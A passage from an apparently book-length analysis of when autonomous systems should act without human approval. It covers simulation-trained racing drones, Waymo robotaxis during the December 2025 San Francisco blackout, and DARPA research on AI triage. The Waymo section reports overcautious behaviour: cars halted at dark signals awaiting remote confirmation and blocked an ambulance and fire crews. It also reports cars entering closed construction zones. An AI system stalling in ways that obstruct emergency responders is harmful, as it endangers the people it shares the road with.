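The work has also moved beyond the X-62A. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot can switch between human and AI control, and the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. DARPA wants to use these aircraft to test AI for combat between several aircraft beyond visual range, and its programme manager said that many hard questions remained about how far people can trust AI in such combat. The X-62A is getting a better radar and more computing power. InternetUA reports that the Air Force received over 30 proposals for new tests when it had planned to choose three.

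### Swift: correcting a simulator with 50 seconds of flight

Racing drones provide much better data because they are cheap enough to crash and nobody keeps their results secret. A human drone racer steers a small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates while wearing a headset that shows video from the aircraft's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies the same kind of course using only onboard sensors and computers.

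One part of Swift estimates the drone's position from motion-sensor readings and changes in the camera image, and corrects the estimate whenever it detects the corners of a gate on its map. The policy, a small neural network, then receives 31 numbers describing the drone's position, speed and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and the previous command. It outputs four numbers, one for total thrust and three for how fast the drone should rotate about each axis.

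The policy learned in simulation. At each step its reward was

reward = *λ* × (*d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ) + view + smoothness − crash

Here *d*ₜ is the distance to the next gate at step *t*, so the first term rewards progress, and *λ* sets how much progress counts. The view term rewards keeping the next gate in the camera's view, and the smoothness term penalises jerky commands. Hitting a gate or leaving the course subtracts five points and ends the flight.

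A hundred simulated drones trained in parallel for a total of 100 million steps. Each flight lasted at most 1,500 steps, so they made at least 66,000 flights. The training took 50 minutes on one workstation.

A policy trained only in this way performs poorly on a real drone, so the researchers corrected the simulator:

1. They flew the real drone through the track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. Cameras around the hall measured its true position and supplied it to the policy.
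2. They compared the drone's own position estimates with the true positions, and its real accelerations with the simulated ones.
3. They added both sets of errors to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

The errors in acceleration were largely repeatable, so for any new situation the simulator looks up the five most similar moments in the flight record and uses their errors to correct its physics. The errors in position were partly random, because fast flight blurs the image and the estimate drifts. The researchers fitted a statistical model that generates new drifts resembling the recorded ones, so the policy had to handle a range of errors instead of memorising one.

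The 50-second figure leaves out the real flight data from the same track that Kaufmann and colleagues had already used to fit the simulator's aerodynamics. But repeating the correction with more data changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round seems to have been enough for this track.

The researchers also compared Swift with three other methods in the simulator. With simple physics and perfect position data, all four completed the course, and the fastest was a method that follows a path calculated in advance. When either the physics or the position data was made realistic, Swift always finished, but none of the others completed a lap. Swift had the advantage of real data, and the others improved when given the same data on position errors, but still only Swift finished reliably. A developer who chose a method by its lap time in the idealised simulator would have chosen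 one that couldn't fly the realistic course.

Three human champions practised on the real track for a week and then raced Swift.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also set the fastest time, by half a second. A pilot evenly matched with its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so Swift's 15 wins show that it could compete with the champions but not that it was better. It lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and only two by being slower. Swift had no information about the other drone, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, while the humans could slow down to protect a lead.

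Swift also depended on the track looking as it had in training. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make Swift fail, whereas human pilots adapt. Human pilots could also keep racing after a crash at full speed if the drone still worked, but Swift had not been trained to do that.

### Randomised simulators and later races

In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology raced in an Abu Dhabi hall where the organisers allowed no external cameras and no precise measurement of the track, so the team couldn't correct its simulator as Swift's developers had. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's alternative, **domain randomisation**. The team varied the physical properties of the simulated drone at random, many of them by 40% or 50%, so that the policy learned to fly a range of slightly different drones. On the fastest lap, real forces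 and motor speeds sometimes went beyond even a 30% variation, and the drone still finished.

The Delft drone won a knockout tournament against three human world champions, and *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) also credits it with a record. The published results are a little less one-sided, because they give no finishing time for any of its three opponents, who presumably crashed, or for the drone in the final. The drone was certainly fast, though, finishing its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. Its last two opponents' best times in other heats were 19.71 and 20.74 seconds.

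At the next season's final, in January 2026, four years after Swift's races, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a different team's AI drone in a best-of-nine contest. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes Kim as waiting for the machine to make a mistake. The mistake came in the deciding race, when the drone hit a gate and, according to Dronelife (2026), could not recover, so a single collision decided the contest.

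Bahnam and colleagues tested each of their policies 100 times in simulation and compared the results with real flights. The simulated lap times were close to the real ones, but the simulated crash rates predicted the real ones poorly because the simulator didn't model the vision errors that caused some real crashes. This is worrying for anyone deciding whether to let an agent act alone in an emergency, since *p* in the inequality is much more like a crash rate than a lap time.

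### What simulation offers that flying can't

Simulation's most obvious advantage is the number of practice flights it allows. No team could fly a real drone 66,000 times in 50 minutes. Simulation can also supply rare events on demand. Airline pilots seldom get a real TCAS instruction, but a simulator could issue one every minute. Each of Swift's practice flights started at a random gate, so the policy could practise the second half of the track without completing the first.

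Training on simulated data can work better than training on real data if the real data are too uniform. In *Deep Drone Racing* (2019), a policy trained on large amounts of simulated data was more robust to changes in lighting and visual distractions than one trained only on real data.

An agent can also fail safely in a simulator, so it can find manoeuvres that people would be reluctant to try. Swift took tighter turns than the champions and sometimes turned to face the next gate later than they did. The AlphaDogfight agent learned its head-on attacks in the same way. How cautious an agent becomes depends on the penalty its designers set for a crash and on whether the simulator includes everything that could cause one.

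### Physics, sensors and surprises

Errors in a simulator's physics are the easiest fault to fix with data from real flights. They mostly repeat, so a short flight can reveal them, as it did with Swift. An agent can sometimes correct for them in flight. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a drone that estimates how fast its motors can still turn as the battery runs down and adjusts its path accordingly. A fighter jet flies over a much wider range of speeds and altitudes, so correcting its simulator would take much more data.

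Wrong sensor input is a harder problem. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), a policy with near-perfect position data from external cameras beat the best times of three champions. The same three later won ten races against Swift. The tracks and race formats differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the difficulty is in knowing where the drone is.

The Delft team discovered one such problem when its drone crashed. Sharp turns and vibration had pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times the force of gravity, and the readings became so inaccurate that the drone lost track of its position. The team then programmed the drone to replace suspicious readings with accelerations calculated from a model of the drone. One policy had crashed in two of four flights before the change and finished all three flights afterwards. The sample is tiny, but the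 team also replayed the recorded data from a crash and found that the corrected estimate tracked the drone's path accurately.

Corrections of this kind can go out of date. The Delft drone's camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle shifted after almost any impact. After each crash or repair, the team flew a slower, safer policy around the track to collect data for a new calibration. Swift's corrections were also specific to one drone on one track.

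Engineers can't use field data to correct a simulator for an event that hasn't happened yet. In Abu Dhabi, the drone's long camera cable bent under hard acceleration and touched other electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images across ten flights. Two of those flights ended in crashes. Engineers can add such a fault to the simulator and let the agent practise it thousands of times, but only after they have seen it. A short test programme may miss it. If a hazard has a fixed chance of appearing on each flight, then after 21 flights without it, that chance could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence.

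Designers can prepare for some surprises without predicting them. The Delft drone ignored images that showed the gates too far from their expected positions, whatever the cause of the mismatch. This let it complete the track with half its images corrupted. When 75% were corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed through one gate before hitting the next.

The X-62A has a safety pilot for such moments, but a person can't rescue a racing drone in the same way. Expert drone pilots take about 0.22 seconds to react, and the Delft drone travels six metres in that time at top speed.

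## Driverless cars in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Unlike the X-62A, which carries a safety pilot, a Waymo robotaxi drives with nobody at the wheel. When its software can't determine with enough confidence how to proceed, the car sends a request to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco set off so many requests that the staff fell behind, and cars stood in junctions waiting for answers. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven more than 100 million driverless miles by then.

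### Dark signals and unanswered requests

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go.

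Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that a car that has sent a request waits until somebody answers. This is approval before action with no time limit, as in the early version of Scerri and colleagues' meeting assistant. The remote staff give advice but do not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

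The city's transport agency, writing on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments, answered Waymo's filing in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The San Francisco Chronicle obtained text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive and described them in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which ran in Mass Transit. The timeline below combines these sources with the starting time from CBT News.

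| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The power cut begins |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic, and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo recalls some cars because its own buildings have lost power. Emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number |
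| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a Waymo blocking firefighters on Grant Avenue, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of Waymo problems than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's co-chief executive texts the mayor that all locations are clear |

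Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours, but the firefighters at the substation had already moved one of the cars. Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to park or drive back to a depot.

The suspension lasted into the next day, Sunday. CBT News reports that it ended in the first half of the day, while Lightsource reports that Waymo announced its return at 7 pm, about 25 hours after the suspension began.

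At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Some reports wrongly gave this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. A two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop each count once, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

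### How a confirmation service falls behind

Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times, so the figures in this example are invented. A city has 800 driverless cars and ten remote staff. Each request takes one minute to answer, so the staff can handle 600 requests an hour. On an ordinary day the cars send 200 requests an hour, and hardly any cars wait. Then the power fails, and every car sends one request within an hour.

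| Situation | Requests in the hour | Staff can answer | Cars waiting at the end | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 200 | 600 | almost none | almost none |
| Blackout, one minute per answer | 800 | 600 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| Blackout, two minutes per answer | 800 | 300 | 500 | 100 minutes |
| Blackout, two minutes per answer, three-quarters of cars no longer ask | 200 | 300 | very few | seconds |

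On an ordinary day these staff are idle two-thirds of the time. That spare capacity is enough when cars get stuck at different times for unrelated reasons, but in a blackout hundreds can get stuck at once for the same reason. If each answer takes two minutes because the junctions are chaotic, the company would need 27 staff to keep up, and most of them would have little to do on other days. Reducing the number of requests is much cheaper than employing that many people.

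The real queue was probably messier. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free one car before another could move. It is hard to free cars in the right order if staff treat each one as a separate case.

The surge also slowed the hotline that police and firefighters use to get a car moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The city needed the hotline most when the approval system was overloaded, but both depended on Waymo's staff having time to answer.

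Firefighters have other ways to move a car, but using them takes firefighters away from the emergency. They can try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release control so a firefighter can drive the car away.

### The case for stopping and the case for going

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation step in its early days out of "an abundance of caution". At a dark junction, a car has to predict whether other drivers will take turns, and a wrong prediction could put it in the path of a bus. Stopping usually only makes people late. In the inequality for acting without approval, the loss *L* is therefore large and the cost of delay *c* is small, so waiting for a person makes sense as long as the person answers quickly.

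A citywide emergency raises both *t*, because of the queue, and *c*, because more emergency vehicles need the road. The San Francisco Fire Department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 am that day, compared with a daily average of 507. A car that stops in a junction may be unable to predict that an ambulance will need the lane ten minutes later.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that Waymo could have avoided the jams by letting cars proceed without this extra check. Whether he is right depends on how often the remote staff prevented a mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one unconfirmed crossing in 5,000 injures someone and that confirmation halves the rate. If all 7,000 crossings had needed confirmation, the check would have prevented 0.7 injuries on average. That would justify many one-minute delays, but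 whether it would justify blocking an ambulance and two fire crews is much less clear.

Waymo's filing contains no such rates. Waymo writes in a footnote that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed the help it received. If many cars would have proceeded correctly without help, *p* and *q* were close and much of the waiting achieved nothing.

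The blocked responses are the strongest evidence against the cautious design, but the city didn't report whether the ambulance's patient was harmed. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Only seven of the 42 came in through 911, which handled 3,978 calls that day. City agencies say they can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

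Besides stopping in the junction or driving through it, a car could send its request before it gets there and pull over if no answer comes within, say, 30 seconds. This would work less well in heavy traffic with no free kerb, but it would be a safer default than waiting in a traffic lane.

### What Waymo changed and what the city wanted

Waymo told the commission that it now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. At a city hearing in March 2026, Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

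One decision about a region therefore replaces hundreds of decisions about junctions. This gives approval in advance, but it removes a check from every car in the region at once. If the software handles some kinds of dark junction badly, many cars could make the same mistake that evening.

Supervisors at the hearing also asked about staffing. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators, some as far away as the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars across the country. Jain said the company could add more as demand rose. The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, but its representative would not commit to that at the hearing. A Waymo had blocked the street during the Grant Avenue fire even though the city sent two of these messages before the dispatcher's call.

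San Francisco asked state regulators to require companies to write emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to test those plans in exercises with city agencies. It also wanted data on the number, length and location of stops. At a conference in January, Waymo had refused to give the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the number three weeks later. The county transportation authority, as SFTWA quotes it, suggested mandatory changes to driverless operations during high-risk events. Waymo told the commission in reply that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the proceeding needed to address.

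A state law passed in 2024 requires the company, from July 2026, to let emergency crews reach a person on its hotline within 30 seconds. During the blackout, the average call lasted five minutes.

### Fireworks, roadworks and floods in 2026

The day before the March hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. On 4 July, dozens of Waymos got stuck in San Francisco's Presidio district as crowds left a fireworks show. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, and one drove over a lit firework with passengers inside, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people nearby lost phone service. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told the station that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at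 once. Marking a region as blacked out would not fix the loss of communications or the shortage of assistants.

In the floods of 18 November, a Waymo stopped in one of the few passable lanes of Oak Street and made the traffic jam worse. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, also describes a rider whose car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half and who could no longer reach customer support. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 am. That was about 40 minutes after the Oak Street incident, whereas in the blackout the suspension came more than three and a half hours after the fire crew was blocked at the substation. The company seems to have become quicker to stop its service, though it had a forecast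 for the storm and no warning of the fire.

On freeways, the cars made the opposite mistake and kept going. After some drove into construction zones in May, Waymo recalled its software and updated it to handle emergency closures and roadworks better (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). In November, three cars entered another closed construction zone, and one appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard" (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

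These incidents make it hard to recommend simply making driverless cars more cautious or less cautious. A car that is quicker to proceed would block fewer ambulances at dark traffic signals, but it could also drive past a row of cones.

### Is normal driving experience of an emergency?

Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. The figure comes from the company, but it is based on a great deal of real driving, so it is good evidence about *p* for ordinary driving decisions. It is almost no evidence about the harm a stalled fleet can do, because it counts only crashes and a car can block an ambulance without hitting anything.

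Waymo had what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some tasks in a field but not others. Its cars had plenty of practice at junctions, and 7,000 crossings in a day added more, but the company had almost no field experience of a citywide blackout. Waymo reports that its confirmation system had worked in smaller outages, but this feedback was misleading because few cars were requesting confirmation, so staff could answer promptly. However much small outages taught the company about dark signals, they could not show how the queue of requests would behave when a third of the city lost power.

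Simulation could supply some of what was missing. Waymo has long tested its software over billions of simulated miles, and engineers can turn off every traffic signal in a virtual city. But even a perfect simulation of one car at one junction would not have shown the problem, which was that too few people were available to respond. The simulation would also have to include the remote staff, the hotline, the phone network and the fire engines. Waymo did not mention simulation in its answer to the regulator about the blackout.

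A company can easily simulate the queue, as the invented example suggests, and can measure how long its staff take to answer. It is much harder to model how drivers, crowds and emergency crews would behave, for the same reasons that surprises were difficult to simulate for AI pilots. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, cut the phone network and block roads all at once. After the blackout, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would handle such an earthquake properly, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Joint exercises of the kind San Francisco requested would be a reasonable start, particularly if they included a phone outage halfway through.

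## AI triage of mass casualties: would medics hand over the decision?

In the San Francisco blackout, a few remote staff had to deal with hundreds of cars at once. The first medic to reach a bombing or a plane crash similarly has too many casualties to treat at once, and has to triage them, which means sorting them by how urgently they need care. If the medic spends two minutes examining each of 30 casualties, the last one waits about an hour, and severe bleeding can kill much faster than that.

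Jeremy Pamplin, a doctor and retired Army colonel, manages a triage competition for DARPA, the agency behind the AI dogfights. In *DARPA Triage Challenge*, he describes current triage as highly subjective, hard to scale up and only poor to moderate at predicting what care a casualty will need. Better instruments could reduce some of that subjectivity, but two medics can also disagree without either being wrong.

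Suppose two people have equally serious injuries, and one of them is the attacker who wounded the other. One medic treats the victim first because the attacker is to blame, while another thinks blame is irrelevant and treats whoever is nearer. More facts about the injuries wouldn't settle their disagreement. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) describes triage as a field where some decisions have no single right answer and experts will disagree. Recognition-primed decision making can help a medic quickly recognize the kind of situation they face, but two medics who recognize the same situation may still have different priorities.

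### From a medic's values to a machine's choice

DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether people will hand triage decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. AI developers usually try to earn trust with technical performance, such as a low error rate, but this programme concentrates on human characteristics, such as tolerance for risk, that developers could build into the algorithm. According to DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024), the programme aims for algorithms that people trust to decide independently.

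The main evidence is *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. They measure four attributes by giving medics difficult triage choices and recording their decisions.

| Attribute | What a medic with a high score gives priority to |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Patients who are less to blame for the situation |
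| Affiliation focus | Patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | The medic's own safety when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | Looking for more casualties over treating those already found |

To build an AI that decides as a particular medic would, researchers first had to write suitable test cases. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of written triage scenarios, each with several possible decisions labelled as high or low on an attribute. The attributes, which included fairness and willingness to take risks, came from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. *ALIGN* (2025) uses prompt instructions to steer a language model's decisions in these scenarios, for example by telling it to give great weight to what patients morally deserve.

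Kitware, a software company in the programme, uses a more indirect method. Its paper *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains that the language model uses a few worked examples to rate how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and gives its reasons. A simple formula, not the model, then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's own scores.

In an invented example, an explosion injures a soldier from the medic's unit and a civilian bystander equally badly. The soldier caused the explosion by ignoring a safety rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model rates treating the soldier first as 0.9 for affiliation focus and 0.1 for merit focus. It rates treating the bystander first as 0.1 for affiliation focus and 0.9 for merit focus. One way to measure how far each choice is from the medic's scores is to add up the differences on the two attributes.

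| Medic's scores | Distance if soldier goes first | Distance if bystander goes first | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation 0.7, merit 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | Soldier |
| Affiliation 0.3, merit 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | Bystander |

The model has to rate the options only once. To serve a different medic, the developers change only the target scores.

*Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which sets out this method, measures accuracy as the percentage of cases in which the AI picks the option whose labels are closest to the target, excluding cases where all the options are equally close. An AI could therefore score 100% and still know little medicine, because the score measures how faithfully it follows a set of values.

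### The study of military medics

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Fifty-two were combat medics, and nearly all the others were nurses, paramedics, emergency medical technicians or physician assistants. The analysis covers 64 of them, and the researchers don't explain why they left out the other 11.

Each participant first completed the attribute assessment, which the researchers used to find the available AI targets that matched that person best and worst. Participants then reviewed the decisions of an aligned AI, a misaligned AI and a baseline AI not steered towards any set of values, and rated how much they trusted each one. The researchers also calculated an alignment score for each AI by comparing its decisions with the participant's own.

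| Test | People | Observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, one attribute at a time | 63 | 189 | *r* = 0.22 |
| Trust, several attributes together | 64 | 256 | *r* = 0.23 |
| Choice between aligned and baseline AI | Not given | 256 | Aligned AI chosen in 85% of forced choices |

Medics trusted an AI more if its decisions resembled their own, and the result is unlikely to be chance. But the correlation is weak, at 0.22, and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The researchers also picked the AIs that matched each person best and worst, which tends to produce a stronger correlation than an ordinary range of AI systems would.

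The two results are compatible, although the 85% sounds far more impressive. A medic might trust two systems almost equally and still pick the slightly closer match every time. Because the choice was forced, even a medic who would rather have kept the decision had to name one of the two, and so counts in the 85% or the 15%. The figure shows which AI medics preferred, but very little about how often they would use one.

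Kitware describes the programme's second-phase target in two different ways. One account says the aim is to raise the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60% to 85%, which the forced choices can test. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same percentages as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, a much stronger claim that the forced choices don't support.

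The attribute scores seem to capture more than how people answer a questionnaire. McVay and colleagues report that the scores predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated. They don't say how large these effects were.

### A lead medic who was an AI

British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, says the trials tested merit and affiliation focus, along with how medics weigh the length and quality of a patient's remaining life. Participants made decisions at a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. Next, they reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" whose priorities matched or clashed with theirs, and said whether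 they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned that the lead medic was an AI only after the exercise.

If participants had known about the AI, some might have refused on principle and others might have assumed that a computer would be right, which would have made the effect of shared values harder to see. But because the AI was hidden, the trial doesn't test whether medics would knowingly delegate to a machine. A medic may assume that a human colleague can recognise shock or notice when a patient stops talking, and might not assume the same of an AI. Dstl had published no results when it described the trials in March 2026.

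### Sharing a medic's values without the medic's skill

Medics' willingness to delegate triage to an AI is not evidence that more patients would survive. An AI with exactly the same priorities as a medic can still miss internal bleeding in a quiet casualty. A written scenario already describes the casualties, but at a real bomb site the AI would have to work out their condition from cameras and sensors, or rely on a person to report it.

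People can also come to trust an AI without being able to judge its competence. To study trust without expertise, Shortland, Cohn and colleagues ran a pilot study that gave simulated triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues more generally that measures such as trust and acceptance, and measures of how well people do the AI's own task, miss important ways in which clinical AI fails to help patients.

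The programme replies that it assumes competence and studies what else people need. McVay and colleagues call their goal "AI beyond competence", and Kitware argues that accuracy alone is not enough when a decision involves an ethical trade-off. This is a fair way to divide the research, because even a highly accurate AI would have to choose between the attacker and the victim, and a medic has good reason to care how it chooses.

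Under the earlier inequality, alignment could even strengthen the case for acting without approval. If two casualties have equal claims and the AI already has the medic's priorities, asking the medic adds delay and would rarely change the answer. Setting the priorities beforehand works as approval in advance. But the AI must first recognise that the claims are equal. If it ranks a victim and an attacker as equally injured when the attacker has a collapsed lung and the victim's wound could wait, a strong merit focus would send the medic to the victim first, and the mistake would look like a moral judgement the medic agreed with. Competence and alignment are therefore hard to separate in use, even though researchers can study them separately.

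Some of the values are also questionable. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so an army couldn't simply copy a medic's preference for his own unit into a machine. Patients might also object to an AI applying one medic's views about blame to hundreds of people. A single medic's unusual view affects the patients that medic can reach, but software could repeat it at every site. McVay and colleagues suggest that a future AI could represent the patient's own priorities about treatment, which would avoid part of this problem.

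### Can machines read a casualty?

Pamplin's competition, the DARPA Triage Challenge, tests the competence that In the Moment assumes. In one half of the competition, teams write algorithms that use real trauma patients' records to predict, at least five minutes ahead, who will need a life-saving intervention. Nine teams competed in the second year, using about 6,000 cases.

DARPA scored the algorithms on balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. It is the average of the share of patients needing the intervention whom the algorithm identifies and the share of other patients whom it correctly rules out.

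| Intervention | Teams above 70%, vital signs only | Teams above 80%, vital signs only | Teams above 80%, full records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood products | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Airway and breathing | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Brain and nerve treatment | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Damage-control procedures | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Chest decompression | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bleeding control | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Full records include laboratory results and medications, which a medic in the field won't have. On five of the six interventions, no team passed 80% using vital signs alone. If ten of 50 casualties need blood and the algorithm is right 80% of the time in each group, it misses two of them and flags eight people who don't need any. That accuracy could help a medic decide whom to examine next, but it is too low for the algorithm to decide alone who gets the last unit of blood. Newer algorithms may do better, but these 2025 results suggest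 that vital signs are only moderately reliable cues, so triage meets Kahneman and Klein's first condition less well than flying does.

In the other half of the competition, drones and ground robots find and assess actors playing casualties. The actors wear make-up that simulates wounds and sensors that record their true heart and breathing rates. In the finals, held in November 2026 at a disaster training site in Texas, robots searched on their own for five minutes before medics entered. The medics could look at what the robots had found before starting triage, and could interact with the robots throughout.

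RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million grand prize in the DARPA Triage Challenge, according to Violante (2026), *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. The team used custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots. In the scenario, a tornado had just struck an open-air market, leaving 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, others were slumped in cars, and some were walking around asking for help. RoboScout had finished third in 2024 and second in 2025, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*.

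The win shows that RoboScout's system worked better with medics than its rivals' did, but it is weaker evidence that the system would save lives. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, only 20% of the score depended on how many severely injured casualties the medics treated before they "died" in the scenario. Half depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties. Teams also earned a bonus if their machines operated autonomously at least 60% of the time. A run by the same medics without robots would better show how much the machines helped.

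Robots can still fail on cases that a person would find easy. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, team member Gaus explains that a casualty might be half-buried in rubble or missing a limb, and that robots will miss anything unlike their training examples. This matters less while medics are also searching, but if a medic skipped an area because the robots had reported it empty, a missed casualty could go without help.

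The competition also suggests a way around one of In the Moment's dilemmas. Medics with high search-or-stay scores are those who would leave a patient to look for others. If drones do the searching, the medic can stay with the patient and still learn where the others are. Nobody has to decide whose values the machine should copy, and a person still makes the treatment decisions.

### AI advice in the trauma room

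Researchers can compare medics' decisions in hospital emergencies with a correct answer. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* with 35 surgeons, physicians and other senior clinicians from six US healthcare organisations. Under time pressure, the participants read 12 invented cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

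In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a display summarised the patient's information, and in a third group it also gave a recommendation at the end. The researchers wrote the output themselves instead of using a real AI so that they could control it, and they made some of the recommendations wrong.

Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone didn't significantly improve their accuracy. But the difference between the two kinds of support wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish whether adding the recommendation helped. Neither kind made clinicians slower.

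This result is more closely tied to patient benefit than a trust rating is, because it measures whether decisions were right. It also supports keeping the clinician in charge. Many participants formed a view as the case unfolded and used the late recommendation to check it. That timing might not suit a real emergency, where information keeps changing and there may be no obvious moment for a final recommendation. Clinicians were also sharply divided, with some valuing the check and others thinking that the advice lacked nuance and could bias them. The researchers chose how often the advice was wrong, so the benefit with a real AI would depend on its actual error rate.

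### What ambulance clinicians worry about

Ambulance crews work in conditions more like a battlefield than a hospital trauma room. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency clinicians from city, private and volunteer services across the United States. The clinicians thought AI might make triage more accurate and improve coordination and training, but they worried about legal liability, privacy, technical failures, extra work and losing their professional autonomy.

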